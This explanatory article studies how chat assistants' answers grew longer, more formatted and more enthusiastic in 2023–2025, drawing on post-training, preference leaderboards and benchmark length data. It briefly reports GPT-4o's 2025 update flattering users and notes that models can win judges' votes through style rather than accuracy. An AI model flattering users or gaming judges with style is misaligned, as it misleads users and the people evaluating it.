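# Why chat assistants came to give longer, more formatted and more enthusiastic answers, 2023 to 2025

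## What is style drift, and where does an assistant's style come from?

Style drift is the change in the length, formatting and tone of AI chat assistants' answers from one generation of models to the next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Developers replace or retrain these models every few months. Between 2023 and 2025, the answers grew longer on many measures. Many users also came to associate them with headers, bullet points, bold type, emojis and a warmer, more excited tone.

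The change is easy to see in answers to a question that needs only one word. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked four models, "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied only "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, added that all the other planets would fit inside Jupiter and gave its diameter in both miles and kilometers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the same year, listed its extra facts in bullets. DeepSeek-v3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote four bullets with labels such as "Size" and "Famous Feature", and ended by calling Jupiter "the undisputed king of the planets".

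All four answers are correct. The example exaggerates the contrast a little, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least verbose of the 76 models tested on YapBench, a benchmark of prompts that need only a short reply. Plenty of answers from 2023 ran to several paragraphs.

### What counts as style

The five components of drift are length, headers, lists, emojis and effusive tone, and they can change independently. Researchers measure length in characters or in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Length here refers to the visible answer. Many recent models write long reasoning before they reply, and Borisov and colleagues excluded it from their counts wherever the vendor reported it separately.

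Headers, lists and bold type come from Markdown, a set of plain-text marks that a chat window turns into formatting. A pound sign at the start of a line makes a header, a hyphen makes a bullet, and a pair of asterisks on each side of a word makes it bold. A script can count these marks, and emojis too. Tone is harder to measure because a person or another model has to read the answer and label it as neutral, friendly or gushing, and labelers disagree. Countable properties of an answer, including tone labels, are called style features.

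Formatting habits may also affect ordinary sentences. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that models' frequent use of em dashes, stock transitions and colons before lists is a compressed form of the same structural habit, and that it persists when a user asks for no formatting. If this interpretation is right, counting headers and bullets misses part of the drift.

Models of the same period also differ in style. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025, since updated) shows several models spelling out the acronym HTTP. All of them get it right, but GPT-5.5 answers briefly, while a Claude model and a Mistral model add bold type and emojis. Each developer's assistant has a recognizable default style, or house style, so an industry average can hide models that changed in the opposite direction.

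Style is usually contrasted with substance. *Does style matter?*, from LMSYS, the research group that started the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, illustrates the contrast with two imaginary models. One writes good code and accurate answers but is terse, while the other makes more mistakes but writes long, flowery, nicely formatted text. Style and substance are harder to separate in less extreme cases. A model that writes out its working on a reasoning problem produces a longer answer and may also be more likely to get it right. LMSYS gives this as an example of a possible confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the effect and so can make it look as if one causes the other.

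Style is also hard to separate from content in advice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. The plain one offers three tips in a single sentence. The other uses headings and lists, and it also covers morning light, alcohol, what to do when lying awake, and when to see a doctor. Cutting it to the length of the plain answer would remove content as well as formatting. Findeis and colleagues define a personality trait as something that distinguishes one model's answers from others' and that people don't commonly count as a capability, so the line between trait and capability depends on convention.

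### How an assistant acquires its manner

Training begins with text prediction. The model works through an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and learns to estimate the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

$$P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The result is a base model. It can imitate almost any style found online, but it has no fixed style of its own and doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

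Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, still one token at a time. The writers of those examples therefore strongly influence the assistant's style. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

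Two 2023 papers suggest that this stage mostly changes a model's style. *LIMA* used just 1,000 examples, all in the uniform style of a helpful assistant, and proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge during text prediction, while later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They fed answers from a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, to the untuned base model token by token, and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. The tokens that had clearly shifted were mostly stylistic, including "Thank", "Great" (as in "Great question"), "However", "Remember", and list openers such as "Here are some" and "1."

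Those percentages suggest that tuning affects style considerably. At each step the base model was given everything the tuned model had written so far, and once an answer contains "Here are some" and "1.", any competent text predictor will continue the list. A handful of tokens can therefore determine the format of a whole answer. Lin and colleagues also found that the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

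Lambert rejects the *LIMA* hypothesis as a general account of post-training, because reinforcement learning can substantially raise a base model's scores on reasoning tests. But that dispute is about capability, and both sides agree that post-training strongly affects style.

Preference tuning comes next. People, or a language model acting as an LLM judge, compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then use the comparisons in one of two main ways:

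- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to score answers as the judges would. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the reward model and adjust the assistant on the pairs themselves, so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

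Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on which token should come next, whereas preference tuning trains it on which whole answer beat another, without giving a reason. If the winning answers tend to be longer, the model can learn to write longer answers along with whatever else made them win. Length bias is a judge's or reward model's tendency to favor the longer of two equally good answers.

Lambert gives one example of a model's answers before and after DPO. When asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with only supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs of unformatted prose. After DPO, its answer contained similar information but was much longer, with two numbered lists, a bullet list and bold labels throughout. This is a single prompt, but the answer was longer even though the developers had used a version of DPO that controls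 for length.

The last layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Editing it doesn't change the model itself, so the edit takes effect immediately. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o start flattering users, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, then fully rolled back the update, which took about a day. The system prompt had no effect on the answers about Jupiter, because Borisov and colleagues sent their questions without one.

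A developer can repeat post-training without changing the product's name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, focusing on personality and helpfulness. Careful comparisons therefore use snapshots, which are dated model versions that the vendor says will not change.

### How a vote becomes a score

A preference leaderboard ranks models by the public's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one, with nine models and 4,700 votes. The site later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. By June 2026 it had collected more than 82 million votes.

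On Arena, a visitor types any prompt, gets two answers side by side from unnamed models, and votes for one of them or clicks "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Votes cast with the names showing don't count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask voters only which answer is better, without telling them what to look for, because a consistent grading rubric is hard to impose on so many people.

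To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single strength score. If models A and B have strengths $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and only the difference matters. The fitting procedure looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable, with a tie counting as half a win and half a loss. For display, Arena converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings. With scores $R_A$ and $R_B$ on that scale, the formula becomes

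$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In late 2023 Arena reported 1201 points for GPT-4's March snapshot and 1152 for its June snapshot. The gap of 49 points means that the March version should win about 57% of the time. It works in reverse too: if the site had only these two models and one of them won 57 of 100 votes, the fit would put them 49 points apart. (The site's operators were wary of this result. They had retired the March version in June, so the two had faced different opponents and perhaps different voters.)

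The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for why people voted as they did. A model that reaches 57% by making fewer mistakes gets the same score as one that reaches 57% by writing tidier lists. In 2024, LMSYS added style control, which includes style features in the calculation to try to separate the two effects. Reward models commonly use the same formula to score individual answers instead of models, so training can also fail to distinguish between these reasons for preferring an answer.

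Arena's votes can also reach developers directly. The company shares de-identified conversation data with them and lets them test unreleased models under codenames.

### Why it matters

The most obvious drawback of longer answers is that they take more time to read. Someone who wanted a planet's name has to find it among the bullets. Vendors also commonly charge developers by the token. At $10 per million output tokens, 100 surplus tokens per answer add a dollar to every thousand answers. Energy use rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. The waste is trivial for one answer, and Borisov and colleagues compare a few dozen unneeded tokens to running an LED bulb for a few seconds, but it adds up because assistants write an enormous number of answers.

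If the judges in an evaluation reward style, a developer can climb the ranking without making the model more accurate, and a buyer who treats the ranking as a measure of quality will choose badly. Lambert notes that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic tests that use LLM judges, added corrections for length.

A long answer can still be good, as the sleep advice shows. The cause of the drift matters because a change that users wanted calls for a different response from one that training produced by accident. There are five possible explanations, and several can be true together. For instance, a model that copies GPT-4 also inherits any effects of GPT-4's preference tuning.

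| Proposed explanation | Where it would act |
|---|---|
| **Leaderboard votes:** developers trained or selected models to win public votes, and voters favored long, formatted, cheerful answers. | Preference tuning, and the choice of which finished version to release |
| **Preference data in general:** paid raters, users and LLM judges favor fuller answers even where no leaderboard is involved. | Preference tuning, through the reward model or DPO |
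| **Imitation of GPT-4:** other developers trained on its outputs, a practice known as distillation, and their models took on its manner. | Supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning where GPT-4 acts as judge |
| **Growing capability:** stronger models know more and can organize longer texts, so they put more into each answer. | Text prediction, and later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |
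| **Product choices:** developers wanted answers that look good in a chat window and feel friendly. | The choice of example answers and reward signals, and the system prompt |

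## How much longer did answers become?

Chat models' answers to exam questions roughly doubled in length between 2023 and early 2025, and those of some developers' models grew much more than that. Answers to questions that need only a word or a single line grew so little that the increase could be due to chance. Ordinary conversation mixes both kinds of question and is harder to measure than either.

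### Exam questions

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the average number of tokens that each dated model wrote on three tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. MATH level 5 is the hardest tier of a collection of competition problems, and the OTIS Mock AIME imitates a contest for strong American high-school students. The averages come from the group's own benchmark runs, according to its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

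The figures below leave out models that reason at length before they answer, which Epoch marks separately.

| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) | June 2023 | 216 | 349 | – |
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) | November 2023 | 532 | 765 | – |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | 588 | 671 | 736 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 797 | 1,300 | 3,812 |
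| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 200 | 259 | 364 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 432 | 493 | 581 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | October 2024 | 354 | 451 | 593 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 591 | 823 | 1,436 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 446 | 433 | 711 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 306 | 344 | 705 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 677 | 731 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 885 | 889 | 1,313 |

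Across all the non-reasoning entries for GPQA Diamond, the median is 371 tokens for models from 2023, 475 for 2024 and 794 for the first four months of 2025. The increase is hard to dispute, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the models aren't a random sample and only 11 of the entries date from 2023.

GPT-4.1 wrote 3.7 times as much on these questions as the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, equivalent to doubling about every year. The growth was uneven, with more than half of it coming in the five months to November 2023, when the average rose from 216 tokens to 532. For the next year OpenAI's main models stayed between 530 and 590, until the November 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 726. On MATH the plateau lasted even longer. The January 2024 preview of GPT-4 averaged 832 tokens, and no later non-reasoning OpenAI model exceeded that until GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

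Other developers' models gave shorter answers for a while. Answers from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama became about 30% shorter between its second and third generations, then more than doubled in length within three months. Anthropic's answers shrank for much of 2024, from an average of 432 tokens for Claude 3 Opus to 421 and then 354 for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average for Alibaba's large Qwen models fell from 397 to 335 tokens before rising to 714.

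Two models built on the same base model can also differ a lot in answer length. WizardLM-2 8x22B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, and the two came out in the same week of April 2024. WizardLM-2 averaged 1,026 tokens on GPQA Diamond and Mistral's own chat version averaged 544, a difference that arose in post-training.

The size of the increase also depends on the test. From the first GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, average answer length rose by 36% on GPQA Diamond, nearly doubled on MATH, and grew fivefold on the mock AIME. Before December 2024, no non-reasoning model in the data averaged more than 1,200 tokens on the mock AIME. By April 2025, some averaged over 3,000, and xAI's Grok-3 averaged 5,545. These are very hard math problems, and most of the text is presumably the model working through them, so the figures are at least as relevant to whether length improved accuracy as to whether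 models became chattier.

All of this evidence comes from benchmark questions rather than chat. Exam questions encourage a model to show its steps, and a model that learned to write out every step of a contest problem could still tell someone the time in Lagos in one line. Epoch AI limited its headline in a 2025 newsletter to "LLM responses to benchmark questions".

### Questions with a one-line answer

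For each of the 304 English prompts in YapBench, Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. If they kept disagreeing about that answer, they rewrote the prompt or threw it out.

The prompts come in three categories. Sixty contain almost nothing to answer, such as a row of smileys or the word "help", so the right response is a brief request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and the remaining 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

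The score for a prompt is the number of characters a model writes beyond the shortest sufficient answer. If $L_i(M)$ is the length of model $M$'s answer to prompt $i$, and $B_i$ is the length of the reference answer, then

$$\text{YapScore}_i(M) = \max\{0,\ L_i(M) - B_i\}$$

For the prompt "Who wrote 1984?", the reference answer is "George Orwell", which is 13 characters long. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984 and published it in 1949." is 50 characters long, so it scores 37, the number of characters beyond the reference. The reply "Orwell" scores zero, because the formula doesn't reward answers for being shorter than the reference.

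Borisov and colleagues rate each model by averaging its median scores in the three categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks first with 22.7, the average of its medians of 18 characters on the near-empty prompts, 36 on facts and 14 on code. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is second with 44.7 and GPT-4 third with 51.2.

The two old OpenAI models in the top three seem to be strong evidence for drift, though the rest of the top ten weakens it slightly, because nearly all of those models are from 2025. They include GPT-5.2, released that December, at 86.8 characters. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is about 36 characters, or six or seven words, and it varies by prompt. GPT-5.2 adds less than GPT-4 to a one-line coding answer (21 characters against 81.5) but more than four times as much when the prompt is nearly empty (190 against 44).

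Borisov and colleagues also plotted excess length against release date for the 57 models whose dates they had. The fitted line slopes upward, with a correlation of r = 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in excess length between models. If there were no trend, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still turn up by chance roughly one time in nine.

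Even that weak result may be unreliable. The comparison includes only models that were still available when the tests ran, around the end of 2025, which excludes most of the assistants people used in 2023. The leaderboard also lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 under undated names, which vendors can point at newer snapshots.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also gave the shortest answers in Epoch's data, at about 100 tokens on GPQA Diamond. Otherwise the two sources differ considerably, and the obvious explanation is that answers grew mostly where the question left room for more detail. A hard physics problem has steps that a model can include or skip. "Who wrote 1984?" has none, so anything beyond the answer is padding, and the newer models didn't pad much more than the old ones. This explanation doesn't fit the near-empty prompts well, because several models write long replies to them even though there is nothing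 to answer.

### Ordinary conversation

Most of what people type into a chat assistant is neither an exam question nor a request for one fact. The natural measure of those answers, the average length of everything an assistant writes each month, mixes changes in the answers with changes in the questions.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens in reply to a trivia question and 600 in reply to a coding question. If four in five questions are trivia and the rest are about code, its average answer is 160 tokens. If usage shifts until half of the questions are about code, the average roughly doubles, to 325 tokens, even though the model hasn't changed.

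OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. *State of AI*, its report with the venture capital firm a16z, found that prompts on the service were getting longer and sessions were gaining turns as developers moved from single questions to chains of actions. OpenRouter serves developers rather than the general public, so its mix of requests differs from ChatGPT's. The report also says that systematic evidence on how people use these models in practice is limited.

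Arena data can avoid the problem because the two models in a battle answer the same prompt. LMSYS published a log of about 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. It leaves out the text of prompts and answers but records each answer's length in tokens. A researcher could use it to compare the lengths of an older and a newer model's answers to the same questions from real visitors.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the log for a different purpose, but they had to deal with another measurement problem. A vendor can change a model's answers without changing the model, by giving it a new system prompt, a different sampling setting or a lower cap on output. If that happened to a supposedly fixed snapshot, the comparison of GPT-4's June and November 2023 versions would partly measure when somebody ran the test.

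Chen and colleagues checked this using answer length. For each fixed model that had been on Arena for at least three months, they estimated whether its answers were growing or shrinking, holding the opponent, prompt length and prompt language constant. The trends were small for the main snapshots, including gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-1106-preview and claude-2.1. They call the eight models that passed a stricter test "length-stable".

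This makes the jump from 216 to 532 tokens in Epoch's data more credible, since both GPT-4 snapshots are on the list. The log would not show a serving change that altered tone or formatting but not length. It ends in August 2024, so it provides no evidence about anything later.

Product names are a much worse guide to answer length than model snapshots. DeepSeek-V3's answers on GPQA Diamond averaged 611 tokens in December 2024 and 1,163 after its March 2025 update, though the name stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers became shorter after its update.

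Chen and colleagues mainly asked whether the voters had changed. They tracked how often people clicked "both are bad" in 1,260,967 votes on pairs of fixed models. For the same pair, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base of about 17%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote.

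The rise also appeared in pairs of models whose answer lengths stayed stable, at 1.16 points a month, so growing answer length doesn't explain it. Meanwhile, how often people chose the better answer barely changed, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes was flat in 2024.

This matters for style drift because much of the discussion relies on users' impressions. People who found an assistant's long answers impressive in early 2023 may have found the same answers tiresome by the middle of 2024. The votes don't come with reasons, so we can't tell from this data whether people became less tolerant of verbosity. Even so, a growing number of complaints is weak evidence that answers got longer, and measuring their length is much more reliable.

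### What goes into the count

Token counts are hard to compare across developers because each developer's tokenizer divides text differently. If one tokenizer averages 4 characters per token and another averages 4.4, the same 2,000-character answer is 500 tokens by the first and about 455 by the second. That discrepancy could easily create or hide a 10% difference between two models, but it couldn't explain the difference between 216 and 797. Borisov and colleagues avoided the issue in YapBench by counting characters. They also left out Markdown marks, so putting a one-line answer in bold doesn't count against a model.

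Counting reasoning tokens can distort the comparison far more. When Epoch tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, the model averaged 591 tokens without extended reasoning and 13,013 with it, 22 times as many. OpenAI's o1 averaged 6,358. A chart that put these models on the same line as GPT-4 would show a steep rise in answer length in late 2024, even though nearly all of the extra text was reasoning rather than the visible answer.

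The choice between mean and median also affects the comparison. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has a mean of 1,043 tokens on GPQA Diamond, against 677 for the middle one and 620 for the largest. The small model may usually give longer answers, or a few extremely long ones may have raised its mean, since small models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. If 95 answers run to 600 tokens and 5 run to 8,000, the mean is 970, but the median, which YapBench uses, is still 600.

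Repeated measurements of the same model can differ. Epoch's data include Mixtral 8x7B twice, under two identifiers with the same release date, probably because the group accessed the model in two ways. One entry has 468 tokens and the other 511. On MATH, the figures are 513 and 595. Differences of 10% or 15% between neighboring models are therefore not worth interpreting, and several of the smaller ups and downs in the table are about that size.

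### GPT-5 and the chat window

Epoch's series ends in April 2025, with GPT-4.1 among the OpenAI models that gave the longest answers. GPT-5 followed in August and gave much shorter answers to at least some questions.

The comparison comes from a paper on physics teaching. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026) mainly tested how models behave when a user tells them they are wrong, but also recorded answer lengths. One of its two questions asked how fast a basketball is going after it rolls down a ramp one meter high, with three speeds to choose from. The other showed a picture of a ball swinging on a string and asked which way it flies when the string breaks. Each model received each question 40 times.

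| Median length of first answer, in characters | Ramp | String |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,432 | 642 |
| o3 | 602 | 333 |
| o4-mini | 353 | 200 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 385 | 200 |
| GPT-5, low | 255 | 207 |
| GPT-5, medium | 205 | 193 |
| GPT-5, high | 184 | 196 |

On the ramp question, GPT-4.1 wrote about 240 words and GPT-5 at medium effort wrote about 35. GPT-5 was also far more likely to pick the best option. After the user objected, GPT-4.1's answers were still longer, with medians above 1,100 characters on both questions, compared with 308 to 481 for GPT-5.

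Hidden reasoning probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-5's answers were shorter than GPT-4.1's. GPT-5 was already much briefer at minimal effort, when it had done little or no reasoning. Its visible answer to the ramp question did get shorter as reasoning effort increased, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano gave their longest answers to the same question at the higher settings. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in the same week as GPT-4.1, also gave short answers. So the contrast is partly between two lines of OpenAI models that were available at the same time in spring 2025, not just between an older generation and a newer one.

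YapBench tests GPT-5 more broadly than the two physics questions do, and its results are more mixed. On single facts, GPT-5 is the tersest model in the benchmark, with a median of 8.5 surplus characters. But it isn't in the overall top ten for brevity, so its medians on near-empty prompts and one-line code must add up to more than 260 characters. GPT-5 was therefore brief about facts but fairly wordy elsewhere. Its successor, GPT-5.2, went back up to a median of 49.5 on facts.

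Dunlap and colleagues sent their questions through the API, the channel that software developers use, as did Borisov and colleagues. But most people use these models in an app or on a website, where the same model can give answers of quite a different length.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, gave the same 100 prompts to GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through both the API and the chat website during one week of October 2025. GPT-5's answers averaged 1,389 characters through the API and 2,752 on the website. Gemini's were shorter on the website, averaging 1,746 characters compared with 2,333 through the API. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

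Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that the companies use different generation settings for the API and the website. The system prompts that companies add to their own apps could also explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell. The study's prompts were unusual too. Because the researchers were studying content moderation, they used statements about topics such as religion, hate speech and drugs, with no harmless ones for comparison. Warnings may lengthen the answers to such statements, or refusals may shorten them. The researchers also gave the API one instruction as a system prompt, but on the website they had to paste it before each question.

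So doubling GPT-5's 205 characters does not give a reliable length for a ChatGPT answer. But most published counts measure what developers received, and someone who typed the basketball question into ChatGPT may well have got a longer reply.

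## How did formatting, emojis and tone change over the same years?

The evidence that answers gained headers, bullets, bold type and emojis is much weaker than the evidence that they got longer. Epoch AI has tracked length over time, but nobody seems to have published comparable counts of these features for successive versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini from 2023 to 2025. Researchers have compared the formatting of different companies' models at a single moment, and one team followed small open-weight models, which anyone can download, from 2024 to 2026. The evidence on emojis consists of one large count of ChatGPT messages and two OpenAI announcements that point in opposite directions. The claim that assistants became more enthusiastic rests mostly on an analysis of a single model, Llama 3, and on people's impressions.

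### Counting the marks

Most counts of formatting use pattern matching, in which a script searches each answer for the characters that produce a header or a bullet. Each of these simple rules produces predictable errors.

| Feature | Usual rule | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Header | One to six pound signs and a space at the start of a line | Counts comments in Python code; misses a bold line that serves as a heading |
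| List item | A hyphen, asterisk or number at the start of a line | Counts dialogue that begins with a dash; misses items typed with a round bullet character |
| Bold | Text between two pairs of asterisks | Misreads the double asterisk that Python uses for powers |
| Emoji | Any character on the official emoji list | Counts a flag or a family as several emojis; arrows and check marks also exist as ordinary text |
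| Excitement | At least one exclamation mark | Counts factorials and code; misses warm answers that don't contain one |

Qiu, Hu and colleagues avoided some of these errors in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). They ran each answer through a program that interprets Markdown much as a chat window does, then searched for bullets the program had missed, skipping any code. They recorded whether each answer contained a list and how heavily it used lists per 100 words.

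Whether formatting is measured as a count or a rate matters because answers were getting longer. If an answer grows from 200 words with four bullets to 400 words with eight, the number of bullets doubles but the rate per 100 words stays at two. A study of raw counts would report an increase in formatting that came only from the added length.

Some researchers want a single formatting score. *MDEval* (2025) describes a simple one that multiplies the count of each formatting element by a weight and adds the results. The choice of weights can easily change which answer scores higher. If a header counts as much as three bullets, an answer with two headers scores higher than one with five bullets, but if headers and bullets count equally, the answer with five bullets scores higher. A language model can grade the formatting instead, but *MDEval* criticizes this method as neither stable nor explainable.

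Simple counts, though flawed, capture much of what readers notice. Qiu and colleagues had eight people judge how similar 90 pairs of answers were in form, ignoring content. Their ratings correlated more strongly with whether the two answers matched in using a list (0.59) than with similarity in length (0.41) or in the use of headers (0.39). The judges agreed far more about form than about meaning.

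### Judging tone

Measuring tone usually requires a person or a language model to read the answers. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduced a classifier based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which puts each conversation into one of five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". The top category is for extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful answers, and the middle one is for calm, factual answers. The classifier is instructed to ignore the user's messages and any cheerfulness that comes from the subject matter. A separate script counts emojis.

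LMArena published an example for each category. In the "very positive" example, a user asks which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The reply opens with "A very specific and delightful question!" and two emojis, then discusses James Dean at length.

The "very negative" example is more debatable. That category is meant for angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive answers, but the example is a blunt but correct reply to a trick question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply explains that nobody can move a country across a bridge and calls the question nonsense. If newer models correct false premises more often, a classifier that labels replies this way could record a colder tone even if the models' ordinary answers had become warmer.

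Qiu and colleagues had a language model check whether each answer opened with a pleasantry such as "That's a great question" or "Sure!", and whether it ended with a stock phrase such as "I hope this helps". These narrower questions are easier to answer consistently, but they miss any warmth in the middle of an answer.

Measuring a trend in tone also requires the same grader throughout. LMArena used GPT-3.5 to rate friendliness in 2024 and Gemini to classify tone in 2025, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

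### What the Arena conversations could show

Arena's published conversations are probably the best raw material for a time series. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, from July 2023, provided 33,000 of them, collected from 20 models between April and June of that year. The data include the full text but no counts of style features, so a researcher would have to count those in the answers with a script.

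In 2025 LMArena released 140,000 conversations collected between April 17 and July 25. By then the site was adjusting scores for style, so this release includes Markdown and token counts for every vote. The two sets cover the beginning and nearly the end of the period. LMArena's post about the later set covers topics, languages and voting patterns, but doesn't give average header or bullet counts by model. Liu (2026) counted headers, bold type, bullets and eight other features in the same data, but used them to predict which answers won.

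A change in the mix of questions can distort average formatting, just as it distorts average length. Coding questions and hard prompts increased substantially on LMArena in 2025 alone, and answers to them probably contain more code blocks and numbered steps than replies to small talk do.

The website's May 2025 redesign also complicates the comparison. Visitors can now keep chatting after they vote, and the site passes the winning answer to the next pair of models as context. A model given an answer full of headers may well use the same format, in which case the count partly reflects another model's formatting. Restricting the comparison to the first vote in each session, about 70% of the votes in the data, would avoid this problem.

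### Five assistants in early 2025

The most detailed comparison of formatting habits covers a single point in time. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave prompts from the same collection to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model and counted six kinds of Markdown in every answer.

Claude used bold type and headers less often than the other four models, and many of its answers had neither. GPT-4o tended to put a header at the top and bold the key point of each numbered item, while Claude wrote ordinary numbered lists and bullets. *MDEval*, from about the same time, also singles out GPT-4o for adding headings, bold type and lists without being asked.

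Sun and colleagues then tested how distinctive these habits were. They replaced all the words in each answer with "xxx", leaving only the formatting, and trained a classifier to guess which model had written it. The classifier was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With the words left in, it reached 97.1%.

The same test was 77.7% accurate on four small open-weight chat models and 38.5% accurate on their untuned base versions, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that formatting habits come mainly from post-training. But the base models were continuing web text instead of answering chat prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

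The five assistants were all available at the same time, so comparing them doesn't show that formatting increased. The comparison does show that a time series has to follow one developer's models, because a chart that went from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would show a sharp drop in headers and bold type, even though the two came out within a few months of each other.

Anthropic's style may also have changed since then. In the more recent HTTP example described earlier, a Claude model added bold type and emojis, but one answer can't establish a trend.

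### Open-weight models from 2024 to 2026

Qiu and colleagues do have a true time series. They took five families of open-weight models (Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute's OLMo, GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai, and IBM's Granite) and chose one release from each family for each year from 2024 to 2026. They removed any formatting instructions from 279 open-ended prompts, then had all 15 models answer each prompt at least 30 times.

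However, they wanted to know whether models were becoming more alike, so they reported distances between models instead of how often each one used a feature. For a yes-or-no feature such as headers, the distance is the share of answer pairs in which one answer has it and the other doesn't. If one model uses headers with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, then

$$D = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

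Between 2024 and 2026 the distance for list use fell by 39.8%, so the model families became more similar in how often they used lists. We can't tell from that figure alone whether they all took up lists or all dropped them, because two models that each use lists in 5% of their answers have the same distance, 0.095, as two that each use them in 95%.

The distance for headers rose by 8%, which is within the margin of error. The distance for stock closing phrases rose by 169%, which means some families changed that habit much more than others.

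It's possible to estimate overall rates from another of the study's figures. Qiu and colleagues also drew 10,000 random pairs of answers from all prompts and from 18 models, the original 15 plus small models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. In a random pair, both answers have the same chance $r$ of containing a header, so the formula becomes

$$D = 2r(1-r)$$

The distance for headers was 0.507. The formula's maximum is 0.5, when $r$ is one half, so roughly half of the answers had a header, allowing for sampling error.

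The distance was 0.368 for lists, which fits a rate of either 76% or 24%, and 0.327 for bold or italic type, which fits either 79% or 21%. The higher rate is much more plausible in both cases because so many of the answers had headers. These are rough estimates for small models pooled across three years, and they don't cover 2023. They suggest that by the middle of the decade a plain paragraph was no longer the usual answer to an open-ended question, at least from models like these.

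Individual models were also very consistent about headers. When a model answered the same prompt twice, one answer had headers and the other didn't in only 8% of cases, compared with 40% when two different models answered it.

### Llama 3's exclamation marks

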